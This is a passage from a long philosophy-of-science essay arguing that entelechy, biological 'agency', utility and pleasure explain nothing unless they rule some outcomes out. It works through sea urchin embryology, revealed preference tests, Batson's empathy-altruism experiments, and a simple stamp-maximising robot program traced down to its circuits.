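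Driesch's critics did not object to entelechies being invisible, since nobody can see a magnetic field either. Driesch made this comparison in a debate with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, arguing that if physicists could introduce magnetism, he could introduce entelechy. Carnap answered that the physicists had also supplied laws, such as the law that a magnetised needle, hung by its middle so that it swings freely, will point north at one end. Driesch offered no comparable law for entelechies.

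In a 1932 book, Frank said that a law of entelechy would have to let us calculate how much of a dividing egg an experimenter can remove before the rest fails to grow into a whole organism. Without such a law, a biologist can credit entelechy with restoring the whole only after seeing the embryo recover. If the embryo had died, he could have said that the entelechy was unable to restore it, so in the terms of the earlier checklist, the explanation rules nothing out.

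Frank thought that purposes and plans had the same fault as entelechies. He allowed talk of heavy bodies striving towards the centre of the earth, because physicists could use mechanics to work out how the bodies would move, what could stop them and how an obstacle would deflect them. But no biologist could describe in comparable detail what an embryo was striving for. Frank would even have accepted miracles as explanations if somebody had stated the laws by which God performs them.

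Frank also attacked Driesch's inference. Driesch had shown at most that known mechanisms could not account for his larvae. He had not considered every possible mechanism, and couldn't know what biologists would discover later. But Frank was just as unwilling to let mechanists fill the gap with made-up physical variables, and said he couldn't force a believer in entelechy to replace it with such a fiction.

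If Driesch's mistake was to offer entelechy as a cause without saying what it would do in given circumstances, then someone who believes only in physical causes can make the same mistake. Staying within physics would be enough to avoid his mistake only if it had been simply to believe in something immaterial.

### How half an embryo makes a whole larva

Biologists eventually found the sort of rule that Frank had asked for. A sea urchin egg has two different ends, called the animal and vegetal poles. The first two divisions run from pole to pole, like cuts that quarter an apple through the core, so each of the first four cells gets a share of both ends. The third division runs around the equator. In the 1930s the Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius separated embryos along the equator. The animal halves typically grew into hollow balls with no gut, while the vegetal halves formed guts and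 sometimes fairly complete larvae. Driesch had got whole larvae because his cells contained material from both ends, so the embryo was an equipotential system only when divided in certain ways.

The cells also influence each other. A few very small cells lie at the vegetal end of the embryo, and if an experimenter moves them to the animal end of another embryo, the cells around them form a second gut. Molecular biologists have since identified many of the substances involved. A protein called β-catenin builds up in the nuclei of cells near the vegetal pole and helps switch on the genes for making gut and skeleton. If researchers block it, the embryo becomes a hollow ball much like those of Hörstadius.

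Another protein, Nodal, helps determine which side of the larva will have the mouth. Cells that release Nodal prompt their neighbours to make it too. They also release an inhibitor, Lefty, which travels further and keeps Nodal production from spreading through the rest of the embryo. This kind of arrangement can re-form after an experimenter removes half the cells.

This leaves the question of how a half-sized embryo gets its proportions right. A simple model, in the spirit of one that the biologist Lewis Wolpert published in 1969, shows that nothing has to measure the whole. Suppose that a row of cells has length *L*, and that a chemical has concentration *c* at one end, falling evenly to zero at the other. At a distance *x* from the first end, the concentration is

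*c*(1 − *x*/*L*).

If cells turn into gut wherever the concentration is above two thirds of *c*, gut forms where *x* is less than *L*/3, the first third of the row. If we then cut the row in half and let the two ends return to their old concentrations, the chemical falls to zero over half the distance, so gut forms up to *L*/6, one third of the new length. Each cell responds only to the concentration around it. Real gradients are seldom this simple and real embryos use several at once, but the model shows that Driesch was wrong about what a physical system could do.

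The rule about cuts also explains Driesch's results without an inner arranger. Embryologists can use it to predict which pieces of an embryo will form a larva, and they can test the predictions on pieces nobody has tried. Roux got half a frog embryo because he had left the dead cell attached. When J. F. McClendon removed one of the two cells completely in 1910, the other could form a whole embryo.

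### The same charge against biological agency

Hardly any biologists would now call themselves vitalists, but a growing number write about the "agency" of organisms. In 2022 the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh argued that gene-focused biology does not fully explain how organisms get their traits, how they inherit them, or where new traits come from. They proposed to fill these gaps by studying agency. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), they define it as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets. They insist that this implies neither consciousness nor intention.

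DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, reply that this is a concept without a research programme. Their main target is the view that organisms pursue goals in a way that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They ask how anyone could know what those goals are. A biologist who sees a stem cell turn into a muscle cell may say that this was its goal, but by the same reasoning, if the cell had died, death would have been its goal. DiFrisco and Gawne call explanations that cite a goal "circular and uninformative" unless biologists can link the goal to something detectable other than the outcome. Popper's Neptune example has the same problem, because nobody could detect the god's anger except by looking at the waves it was supposed to explain.

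Sultan and her colleagues define a goal as a state that a system reliably reaches or maintains by making adaptive responses. This definition still leaves "adaptive" to be explained. Male *Antechinus*, small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they become anaemic, bleed internally and die soon afterwards. An observer would probably call this self-destructive. The only way to find out whether it is adaptive is to count offspring, which means explaining it by natural selection.

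Wound healing is another of their examples. Saying that a cut closes because the organism is an agent with the goal of healing doesn't help predict when healing will go wrong, for instance by producing a tumour. Nor can any experiment remove the agency and keep everything else the same. Researchers instead describe how signalling molecules lead from clotting to inflammation to the growth of new tissue, and they can interfere with each step to see what happens.

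DiFrisco and Gawne also object to describing bacteria as making "decisions". *Escherichia coli* digests glucose in preference to lactose. When glucose is scarce and lactose is available, two regulatory proteins detect the change and the bacterium switches on its genes for digesting lactose. A shallow layer of liquid on a hot plate also switches between patterns of flow, depending on its state and the heat it receives. Since nobody thinks the liquid is choosing, this kind of switching isn't enough to show that the bacterium is.

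Some writers hope that attributing a little agency to bacteria will help explain how human agency evolved. Critics answer that birds didn't get flight from ancestors that could already fly a bit without wings. Describing the ancestors that way would make the evolution of flight sound less abrupt without explaining it. The mistake resembles Soares's example of explaining a red wall by saying it is made of tiny red atoms, but it assigns the unexplained property to ancestors instead of parts.

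Some critics question their opponents' motives. In *The intellectual vacuity of attributing “agency” and “purpose” to organisms* (2024), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne wrote that authors funded by the John Templeton Foundation were dressing up an old concept. DiFrisco has also suggested that some people use the ambiguity of "agency" to make room for a "quasi-spiritual reality". These suspicions may be fair to some of the people involved, but they don't bear on whether the explanations are circular. Even Driesch, an honest and capable scientist, gave an empty explanation.

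### What Ball and Sultan say in reply

The science writer Philip Ball has defended agency in several places, including a 2023 survey for the John Templeton Foundation that discusses how to accept agency as real without any "extra-physical influences". In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, Ball concedes that some proponents have made the claims that DiFrisco and Gawne attack. He himself sees agency as a phenomenon that mechanisms produce, and he thinks DiFrisco and Gawne have mistaken it for a rival explanation. By their reasoning, he says, a chemist could dismiss photosynthesis because light absorption and electron transfers already explain everything about it, even though photosynthesis is simply the name for what those processes together make up.

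Ball adds that natural selection cannot be the whole explanation of goal-directed behaviour. Pointing out that vision was adaptive does not explain it without some account of optics or nerves. Foxes evolved to chase hares, but that doesn't tell us when a particular fox will give up or which way a particular hare will turn. DiFrisco and Gawne already accept part of this. They hold that mechanisms explain how a behaviour works and selection explains why organisms have it, which is the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. But they doubt that there is a third question for agency to answer.

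Ball accepts that the critics have a good point about circularity and tries to answer it. The fox's goal is to catch the hare whether or not it succeeds, and researchers can in principle find the circuits in the fox's brain that govern the chase. So there is evidence for the goal apart from the outcome. He thinks the same is true of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Even if it misses its bacterium, he says, it would be odd to suppose that its movements had tracked the target by coincidence.

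The phage is a poor example because phages cannot propel themselves. A free phage drifts at random until it bumps into a suitable cell, so there is no pursuit for the circuits or the coincidence to explain. A white blood cell chasing a bacterium would have served Ball better. It crawls along a trail of chemicals, and if an experimenter moves the source, the cell changes direction. The two cases look similar to someone who knows only that something small ended up attached to a bacterium, and only an investigation of how they move can tell them apart. This supports the demand for evidence other than the outcome, and the white blood cell shows that some attributions of goals can meet that demand.

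According to Quanta Magazine, Sultan replies that her critics have misunderstood the proposal. She says that agency is the physical outcome of natural processes, with nothing "supra-materialistic or otherwise spooky" about it, and that its widespread existence is a testable hypothesis.

If Chen is right about the history, the first half of this reply answers an objection Frank didn't make, that entelechy was spooky. He rejected appeals to purpose for the same reason he rejected appeals to entelechy, and agency could be entirely physical and still explain nothing. The claim that agency is testable is much more relevant. But testing whether organisms regulate themselves would not settle much, because DiFrisco and Gawne agree that they do. The test would have to be of something that follows from an organism's agency but not from what physiologists already know about its parts.

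### Regulation or entelechy

Embryologists still say that sea urchin embryos show "regulation", meaning that the embryos can make up for lost or rearranged cells. The word describes what Driesch observed, and researchers kept using it while they worked out the gradients and signals that produce regulation. They no longer use "entelechy", which Driesch proposed as the cause.

Ball uses "agency" as embryologists use "regulation", so the comparison with vitalism doesn't count against him. His critics can still ask whether the word refers to one phenomenon or many. The philosopher Samir Okasha suspects that the word is often just a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability of organisms to respond differently in different conditions, which biologists have always known about.

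The comparison with vitalism works better against anyone who says that an organism did something because of its agency. It also has some force against the argument from explanatory gaps. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh say that selection on random genetic mutations cannot by itself explain the origin of novelties such as the vertebrate eye, which is uncomfortably close to Bergson's argument about the scallop's eye. They are in a better position than he was because they want to fill the gap with the way organisms respond to their surroundings as they develop, which biologists can study in a laboratory. But if those studies succeed, the mechanisms they uncover will explain the new traits, and it isn't obvious what the word "agency" will add.

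A term can be useful without adding anything to the final explanation, though. Bourrat and Barron (2026) take a position between the two camps in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. They think that talk of goals is often a useful shorthand and a good source of testable hypotheses. "The heart is for pumping blood" is enough for many purposes, and the full mechanical explanation would fill a book. But people can take the shorthand literally and stop looking for the mechanism. Biologists once thought that the role of worker bees was to serve their queen, which hid the extent to which the workers collectively control her. Bourrat and Barron reject any goal-directedness that is irreducible even in principle.

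They also propose a rough test for which things are candidates for having goals. Something passes if it could keep itself going and reproduce after being moved to a random place in its normal environment. A bacterium or a colony of honey bees usually could, but a single human gene or a heart could not, because it has to sit in a particular place in a larger system. They admit that the result depends on what counts as the normal environment, and they deliberately leave open whether the things that pass really have goals.

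The test at least doesn't depend on guessing a goal from an outcome, but it sorts things into candidates and non-candidates without predicting what any of them will do. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* sets a higher standard, proposing that an adequate account should satisfy two conditions, which he calls causal location and explanatory indispensability. The critics insist most on the second, since they think biologists can already explain everything in question without mentioning agency.

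In July 2026 the two sides were still far apart. Ball, who has taken part in the argument himself, concedes in his Quanta Magazine essay that no proper theory of agency exists yet, though he is cautiously optimistic about getting one. Henry Potter, who has worked on the problem with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, thinks researchers should develop indicators for measuring different dimensions of agency. Success would give biologists the kind of rule Frank wanted from Driesch. They could, for example, score two organisms beforehand and predict which will cope better with a food neither has encountered.

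## Utility and pleasure as counters that fit any choice

Embryologists gave up entelechy because nobody could say in advance what it would do. People still often explain choices by utility and pleasure, which are open to the same objection. In economics, a utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Someone who maximises utility picks the available outcome with the highest number. If any function is allowed, anything that behaves maximises some utility function, so saying that people maximise utility doesn't tell us how they will behave.

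### A utility function for anything

The proof is short. Take any agent and consider its history, meaning everything it does and everything that happens as a result. Many histories were possible and one of them occurred. Call that one *A*, and define a function *u* by

*u*(*A*) = 1, and *u*(*h*) = 0 for every other history *h*.

No history has a value above 1, and only *A* reaches it. So the agent did exactly what something bent on maximising *u* would have done. The proof uses no facts about the agent, so it works for a saint, a burglar, someone who tosses a coin before every decision, and a brick falling off a roof. It also rules nothing out. If the burglar had stayed at home, *u* would have given the 1 to the history in which he stayed at home. (Researchers have since proposed measures of goal-directedness that ask how much a utility function helps to predict a system, which for a brick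 is hardly at all.)

The function *u* can't have produced the burglary, because the theorist had to see the burglary before writing *u* down. *u* could have played a part only if something had encoded it beforehand. A player piano comes close to this, because its paper roll fixes every note before the music starts. You could say that the piano gives the value 1 to one tune and 0 to all the others, but anyone can take out the roll and inspect the holes, which explain the tune without the function.

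A utility function can also be assigned before the person acts, which avoids the circularity. If a program already predicts what a person will do, we can add a step that gives 1 to the predicted action and 0 to every other action, then outputs the action with the highest value. The new program maximises a utility function and predicts as well as the old one. But the added step doesn't improve the predictions, and it could be added just as easily to a program that predicts badly. At most, it puts very different agents into a common format, which may help a theorist prove something about all of them at once.

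Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they try to infer a goal from behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) start from an agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, and look for the rewards that would make this policy the best one. They observe that a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every policy then earns the same amount and is therefore optimal. To rule this out, they add requirements, such as that departing from the observed policy should reduce the agent's reward as much as possible.

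The economist Joan Robinson called utility "a metaphysical concept of impregnable circularity" in *Economic Philosophy* (1962). She explained that utility is the quality in goods that makes people want to buy them, and people's wanting to buy goods is the evidence that they have it. Popper's example of Neptune is circular in the same way, because the rough sea is both what Neptune's anger explains and the evidence that he is angry. By 1962, some economists had been trying to avoid this circularity for more than twenty years.

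### Two shopping trips that no sensible function fits

Economists avoided this circularity by limiting what a utility function may depend on. Paul Samuelson began this approach, known as revealed preference, in 1938. Economists who use it look only at prices and purchases, and test whether one fixed set of preferences could explain all the purchases.

Suppose on Monday apples cost £1 a kilo and pears £2, and a woman buys one kilo of apples and two of pears. On Tuesday apples cost £2 and pears £1, and she buys two kilos of apples and one of pears. With apples listed first, she bought (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1).

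| | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1, 2) | £5 (bought) | £4 |
| Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | £4 | £5 (bought) |

Each time, the bundle she didn't buy was cheaper. On Monday she could have bought (2, 1) and spent the remaining £1 on another kilo of apples to get (3, 1). She chose (1, 2) instead, so it must be at least as good as (3, 1). If she always prefers more, (3, 1) is better than (2, 1), so (1, 2) is also better than (2, 1). The same reasoning about Tuesday, with an extra kilo of pears, makes (2, 1) better than (1, 2). No function can represent both preferences, because it would have to give each bundle a higher number than the other.

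The argument depends on two assumptions, that she prefers more to less and that her preferences stay the same overnight. Without the first, a function that gave every bundle zero would fit both trips, just as zero reward fits every policy. Without the second, a function could treat Monday's pears differently from Tuesday's and so fit any choices. The trivial function *u* fits any choices in the same way, since it assigns values to whole histories and each history happens only once.

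With these limits in place, an economist could have forecast the woman's Tuesday purchase on Monday evening. With £5 to spend at Tuesday's prices, she could buy up to two and a half kilos of apples and put the rest of the money into pears. The theory implies that she will buy less than one and two thirds kilos of apples. A purchase with more apples than that would have cost less than £5 on Monday, when she preferred to spend her £5 on (1, 2). Choosing it on Tuesday would contradict that preference, because she could still afford (1, 2) with £1 to spare. The theory therefore excludes a third of her options in advance, including the one she chose.

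In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat found a way to test whether a utility function fits a buyer's purchases, for any number of goods and shopping trips. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) sets out a modern version. One bundle is revealed preferred to another if the buyer chose it when the other cost no more, or if a chain of such choices connects them. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function on which more is better fits a finite list of purchases if and only if the buyer never bought a bundle when one revealed preferred to it was strictly cheaper.

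Equivalently, there must be a utility level *U* and a positive number *λ* for each trip such that, for every pair of trips *s* and *t*,

*U*ₜ − *U*ₛ ≤ *λ*ₛ(*p*ₛ*q*ₜ − *p*ₛ*q*ₛ).

Here *p*ₛ*q*ₜ is what the bundle from trip *t* would have cost at the prices of trip *s*, and *λ*ₛ can be read as the value of an extra pound on trip *s*. For the apples and pears, the inequalities require *U*₁ − *U*₂ ≤ −*λ*₂ and *U*₂ − *U*₁ ≤ −*λ*₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂), which is impossible when *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both positive.

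A computer can check whether any utility function of this kind fits a list of purchases. If one does, then so does a concave function, roughly one on which each additional unit of a good adds less utility than the last. Concavity is therefore one assumption about utility that a list of purchases cannot refute once the buyer has passed this basic test.

Real purchases sometimes don't fit a single utility function. In 1995 Gross tested whether the people in an American survey could all share one, and concluded that they could not. Crawford and De Rock also point out that a household with several decision-makers may have no utility function of its own, even if each member has one.

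### How much a pass is worth

Beatty and Crawford (2011) observe in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* that when choices pass a revealed preference test, the result could be a major success for economic theory or a sign that almost any choices would have passed.

The apples and pears show how this can happen. A shopper with no preferences might spend £5 each day on a combination of apples and pears picked at random from all those the money will buy. On each day, only a third of the possible purchases would have cost less than £5 at the other day's prices. The shopper fails the test only by picking from that third on both days, which has a probability of one in nine, and so passes about 89 per cent of the time.

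Some data can't contradict utility maximization. If a family gets richer every year while prices hardly move, it can always afford what it bought the year before, and it could never have afforded this year's purchases in an earlier year. Any change in what it buys is then consistent with some fixed utility function.

Beatty and Crawford correct for this with a measure that the economist Reinhard Selten had justified from axioms. The score is *r* − *a*, where *r* is the share of people who pass and *a* is the share of all possible behaviour that would pass. If 90 per cent of real shoppers passed the test with the apples and pears, the theory would score only about 0.01. The trivial function scores zero because all possible behaviour passes, so *r* and *a* are both 1.

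The data came from a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers, according to an earlier working paper (Beatty and Crawford, 2010). Beatty and Crawford conclude that their approach can radically change economists' assessment of how well the theory performs. A high pass rate alone is therefore weak evidence that people maximise utility.

A failure also needs interpretation, since one careless purchase can cause it. Afriat suggested measuring how much of the budget a buyer appears to waste. The woman with the apples and pears spent £5 each day when £4 would have bought a bundle revealed preferred to the one she took, so she wasted a fifth of her money. A failure that cost her a penny would count much less against the theory.

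### A summary of choices or a cause of them

If a shopper passes even a demanding test, some utility function fits what she buys, but that function may not correspond to anything inside her. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Samir Okasha (2016) contrasts two readings of such functions. He says most economists adopt the behaviouristic reading, on which utility merely represents a person's preferences, while most philosophers adopt the mentalistic reading, on which utility is psychologically real.

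On the first reading, utility is a summary of choices, and Robinson's objection doesn't apply because utility is no longer meant to explain them. If "apples have more utility for her than pears" just means that she is disposed to take apples over pears, then she doesn't take the apples because of their utility. The summary can still be useful, as "opium puts people to sleep" is. A grocer can use it to predict what she will buy tomorrow, and it suggests that today's purchase wasn't due to chance.

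The second reading treats utility as an inner cause, which could explain a choice but needs evidence other than the choice itself. Okasha thinks this reading is better for describing how people actually decide, while the summary reading remains indispensable for saying how they ought to decide. The problem arises when someone defends utility as a summary, which is safe because it implies so little, and then uses it as a cause.

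Psychologists had a similar argument about learning. In the early twentieth century, Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, which holds that animals tend to repeat actions that have satisfying effects. Later psychologists spoke of reinforcers, and defined a reinforcer as anything that strengthens the action it follows. Under that definition, the law means only that actions grow stronger when they are followed by something that strengthens them.

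Paul Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, showed how to break the circle. Suppose a rat presses a lever more often once food pellets start to follow each press. Calling the pellets a reinforcer adds nothing to that observation. But an experimenter can then predict that the same pellets will train the rat to turn left in a maze or to pull a string, and the prediction might fail. Meehl's law of effect says that whatever strengthens one learnable action will strengthen others. This resembles holding a utility function fixed from Monday to Tuesday, since in both cases the theorist fits the explanation to one occasion and tests it on the next.

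In the 1970s the psychologist Sara Shettleworth found that rewarding hungry hamsters with food made them dig and rear up more often, but had little effect on how much they washed their faces. So food reinforces some actions much better than others, and the simplest form of Meehl's law is false.

Independent evidence, however, does not supply a mechanism. A psychologist who knows that food pellets reinforce maze running as well as lever pressing can predict what a rat will learn, but still has to find out how the pellets produce that learning.

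### The retreat to micro-pleasure

Pleasure differs from utility in that nobody doubts it exists. In Soares's second story, the naive philosophers meet some human beings who, for the first few weeks, do only what brings them pleasure, such as eating good food or earning money to spend on enjoyable things later. The philosophers decide that humans are pleasure-maximisers. Then one of the humans gives a lot of money to charity. The philosophers reply that giving must have brought more pleasure than spending would have done. Then a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child, and one of them starts to explain that the "micro-pleasure" of choosing to jump must have outweighed everything else. (They make the same move when the robot refuses a higher stamp count.)

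Their reply about charity is plausible. Many people do enjoy giving, and a psychologist could ask donors how they felt and whether they had expected to feel that way. The reply about the mother is weaker. She may not live to enjoy anything, so the philosophers have to place the pleasure in the instant of choosing, where nobody has measured it, and assume however much of it is needed to explain her choice.

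Crawford and De Rock report that in 1988 the economist Hal Varian proved that no set of purchases can fail the revealed preference test if the prices or the quantities of even one good are missing from every observation, because some values for the missing numbers will always make the purchases pass. Micro-pleasure has no measured prices or quantities, so an account that counts it as a good can fit any choice.

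Soares also objects that the philosophers treat the action itself as the goal. The mother jumps because of what she expects jumping to achieve. People do sometimes value an action for itself, as with dancing, but if the mother valued jumping that way, she would have a reason to jump even with no child in the road.

A theory of pleasure is much better when it says where to look for the pleasure, because evidence can then count against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* describes one such theory, which the philosopher Carolyn Morillo proposed in 1990. Relying mostly on studies of rats, she argued that the brain's reward centre, which drives motivation, is also its pleasure centre, so that pleasure is the basic reward. She admitted that this was highly speculative. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues later manipulated rats' brains and found that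 an animal's motivation to get something can vary independently of how much it likes it. This counts strongly against Morillo's theory, whereas no finding about rats could count against micro-pleasure.

### Whose satisfaction it is

The philosophers' theory about humans is a version of psychological egoism, the view that all our ultimate desires are for our own benefit. A desire is ultimate if we want its object for its own sake. A woman who wants to walk to Main Street only to get an espresso has no ultimate desire to be there. Egoists accept that people often want to help each other, but think they want this for the sake of something else, such as praise or a quiet conscience. In one story, Abraham Lincoln argued for egoism, broke off to rescue some drowning piglets, and then insisted that he had done it for his own peace of mind.

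The claim that everyone acts from self-love can be made true by definition, but then we learn nothing from it about what any creature wants. Bishop Joseph Butler described an argument for egoism that does this in 1726. According to the argument, everyone acts from self-love because they act on their own desires, and the pleasure of gratifying a desire belongs to the person who has it. Butler answered that, on this way of speaking, "no creature whatever can possibly act but merely from self-love".

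The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1965) traced the mistake to two meanings of "satisfaction". A desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about, whereas a person is satisfied when they feel pleased or content. In an example from Bernard Williams, a madman wants a chimpanzees' tea party in the cathedral, and he could leave instructions for one in his will. If the party takes place after his death, his desire is satisfied, but he feels nothing. So the truism that people act to satisfy their own desires does not imply that what they desire is a feeling of their own. The argument confuses who has a desire with what the desire is for, as the philosophers did with the robot.

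Butler also argued against egoism. He thought people enjoy eating food more than they would enjoy swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food, so the pleasure depends on an earlier desire for something other than pleasure. Likewise, a runner who comes second is happy if she hoped to finish in the top three, but miserable if she only cared about winning.

Butler's argument doesn't refute egoism. Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson pointed out in 1998 that the egoist can accept everything Butler says and add that an ultimate desire for pleasure produces the desire for food, which leads to eating and then to pleasure. Butler could reply that the desire for food is itself ultimate, but that is the point in dispute. His argument does show that the egoists' favourite evidence, that pleasure follows, isn't enough to establish that people act for pleasure, because it would also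 follow if people wanted the food or the race for its own sake.

Feinberg suspected that egoists would let no behaviour count against their theory, in which case they were only redefining "selfish". Some egoists probably do this, but others can say what would make the theory false, which is a single ultimate desire for something other than one's own benefit. Such a desire is hard to detect, because a person who wants to help for its own sake may act exactly like one who helps for a reward.

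### Elaine and the electric shocks

In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Batson began to look for situations in which egoistic and altruistic motives would lead people to act differently. Batson and Shaw (1991) say in *Evidence for Altruism* that psychologists had long assumed that every intentional action has an egoistic motive. Batson's alternative, the empathy-altruism hypothesis, is that feeling empathy for someone in need produces an ultimate desire to benefit that person.

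It was already fairly clear that empathy makes people more likely to help. The egoist can easily explain this, since watching someone suffer is unpleasant and helping ends the discomfort. But leaving the room would also end it. If the egoist is right, people who feel empathy should help less often when they can easily leave. If Batson is right, being able to leave should make little difference to them, because the other person will still be suffering after they have gone.

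The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes one of the experiments. Students watched a video of another student, Elaine, who appeared to receive electric shocks at random while she worked on a task. They believed the video was live, but it was a recording and Elaine was acting. Elaine said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

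The experimenters told some students that they could leave if they said no, and others that saying no meant watching eight more rounds. They also gave each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. The answers closely matched those of half the students, which was meant to increase their empathy, and were very different from those of the other half.

Batson, Duncan and colleagues published the results in 1981, in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* These are the proportions who agreed to take the shocks:

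| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 18% | 91% |
| Hard to leave | 64% | 82% |

Students with little empathy mostly left when they could, as the egoist expects. Nearly all of those with high empathy offered to help, even when they were free to leave. Each group had only 11 women, so the 18 per cent is two people. But Batson's team ran six experiments on escape, with two kinds of need, and found much the same pattern in five of them.

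In the exception, Batson's team told the students that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who reported a good deal of empathy then tended to leave when leaving was easy. The team had predicted this result, reasoning that enough pain would override a real desire to help. The prediction weakens the suspicion that Batson treated altruism as the football coach treated his players' nerves, taking help as evidence of it and refusal as a sign that something else had outweighed it.

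### How egoists have replied

The best egoist reply is that people who feel strong empathy may expect to keep thinking about Elaine after they leave, so walking out would bring them no relief. Most of us would expect this if we abandoned our own mother in distress. On this version, egoism predicts the same helping rates as altruism. In 2009 Stocks and his colleagues tested it by varying how easily people expected to forget the victim. Even when people expected to forget easily, those who felt more empathy still helped more.

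Other egoists suggest that people help because they fear disapproval, especially when they feel sympathy for the victim. To test this, Batson's group had students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and invited them to spend time with her. Half of the students believed that nobody would know if they refused, because their replies went back in sealed envelopes and Janet would not learn that anyone had asked them. The other half knew that Janet and the experimenter would find out. In both conditions, students told to imagine Janet's feelings offered her more time than the others did, so fear of disapproval can't account for the whole effect of empathy.

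Even with a sealed envelope, some participants may still have expected God to punish them if they refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this possibility and says that nobody has systematically explored it. It seems less promising than the explanation about memory, but an experimenter could start by comparing believers with atheists.

Cialdini and his colleagues proposed in 1997 that empathy blurs the boundary between people, so that someone who helps a friend is in a sense helping themselves. They asked participants to choose between pairs of circles that overlapped more or less, and to say how far they would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person. The egoist needs the helper to believe that she and her friend are the same person, but she can choose heavily overlapping circles without believing that. A woman who saves for the old age of a friend very like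 her is not looking after herself. Batson's group also found faults in the studies' methods, and when they ran two experiments without those faults, empathy again played a clear part in helping.

The hardest reply to refute is that people help for internal rewards, such as a warm glow or freedom from guilt. Batson tested several of these rewards and found evidence against each, but Sober and Wilson thought that an egoist could always propose a subtler one. They compared people who help for the glow to a heroin addict who can get heroin only by helping others. Nobody would call the addict an altruist.

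Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, distinguishes an addict who helps because he believes it will get him heroin from Barry, who wants his father to be well and gets a warm feeling from wanting it. Barry's feeling comes from caring about his father, and he need not have any belief about the connection. Getting the feeling doesn't show that he is after it. An egoist could say that Barry has the belief unconsciously, but would then need evidence of it apart from the fact that Barry helps.

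Sober and Wilson hoped that evolution could settle what experiments could not, so they compared two motives that natural selection might have given parents to care for their children. A parent who ultimately wants only pleasure must believe that caring for the child will bring the most pleasure, and will stop if that belief fails. A parent who simply wants the child to do well doesn't need the belief, so Sober and Wilson argue that this motive is more reliable and more likely to have evolved. Brunero replies that selection acts on what parents do. A parent who reliably wants the child to do well, but only because of some inner reward, would behave in the same way, so that motive would be just as likely to evolve. If the two kinds of parent did behave differently, psychologists could look for the difference without relying on the evolutionary argument.

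The origin of a desire is different from its object. Some people overlook this when they argue that evolution supports egoism because our desires exist thanks to their effects on our ancestors' genes. Thirst may have evolved because it helped our ancestors reproduce, but a thirsty person still wants water. William James compared this to a steamship, which burns coal all the way across the ocean, though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

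In 2018 McAuliffe and his colleagues confirmed the link between empathy and helping in a larger, preregistered online study of 680 people. But Batson argues for altruism by eliminating rival explanations, and he has left out some that are not egoistic. People might help because they ultimately want to do their duty or to comply with the norms they grew up with. If so, egoism is false, since a desire to comply with a norm is not a desire for one's own benefit. It would not follow, however, that anyone in these experiments wanted to help Elaine for her own sake.

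## Building a choice from parts that do not choose

Even if psychologists settled what Elaine's helpers ultimately wanted, we would still not know how a brain, or anything else, can act on a want. That is what the philosophers were asking about their robot. The robot is the easier case because its program is simple enough that Soares describes it in three sentences, and a student could write a small version in an afternoon.

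### The program and its trace

In a small version, the world model can be a short list of numbers in memory. Suppose the inventory sensor registers two stamps and twelve bottle caps. The robot's eyes pick up a loose stamp on a table, an envelope containing three stamps, and a trader who gives three stamps for twelve bottle caps. The program then does this:

1. Write the latest sensor readings into the model.
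2. Set one register, BEST, to −1 and another, ACTION, to 0.
3. Take the next action on the list. Copy the model into a spare part of memory, make the changes stored under that action, and read off the number of stamps held. That number is the prediction.
4. Subtract the prediction from BEST. If the answer is negative, copy the prediction into BEST and the action's number into ACTION.
5. If any actions are left, go back to step 3. If not, send the number in ACTION to the motors.

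The changes stored under trading are to add three stamps and take away twelve bottle caps. Since the robot already holds two stamps, the prediction is five. Here is the trace for all four actions:

| Action | Prediction | BEST minus prediction | BEST afterwards | ACTION afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stay put | 2 | −1 − 2 = −3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2. Trade the bottle caps | 5 | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 | 2 |
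| 3. Pick up the loose stamp | 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 4. Take the envelope | 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 | 2 |

So the robot trades its bottle caps. (BEST starts at −1 because no prediction can be that low, which means that the first action always gets in.)

Picking the best action comes down to step 4, which is a subtraction, a test of sign and a copy, all of which a circuit can do. Suppose the circuit stores each number as four bits, using the standard code in which negative numbers begin with 1. To get −5, it flips every bit of 5 (0101) to get 1010, then adds 1 to get 1011. At the second action, BEST holds 2 and the prediction is 5, so the circuit adds 0010 and 1011. The result, 1101, begins with 1, so it is negative.

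A wire runs from that first bit to the two registers. When the voltage on the wire is high, the registers take in whatever is at their inputs, so BEST becomes 5 and ACTION becomes 2. At the third action, 5 − 3 comes out as 0010. The first bit is 0, the voltage stays low, and the registers keep what they had. (Four bits cover the numbers from −8 to 7, which is enough if no prediction goes above 7.)

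The adding is also mechanical. Each column has a small circuit that takes the two bits in that column and any carry from the column to its right. The circuit outputs a 1 if an odd number of these three inputs are 1, and it sends a carry to the left if at least two are.

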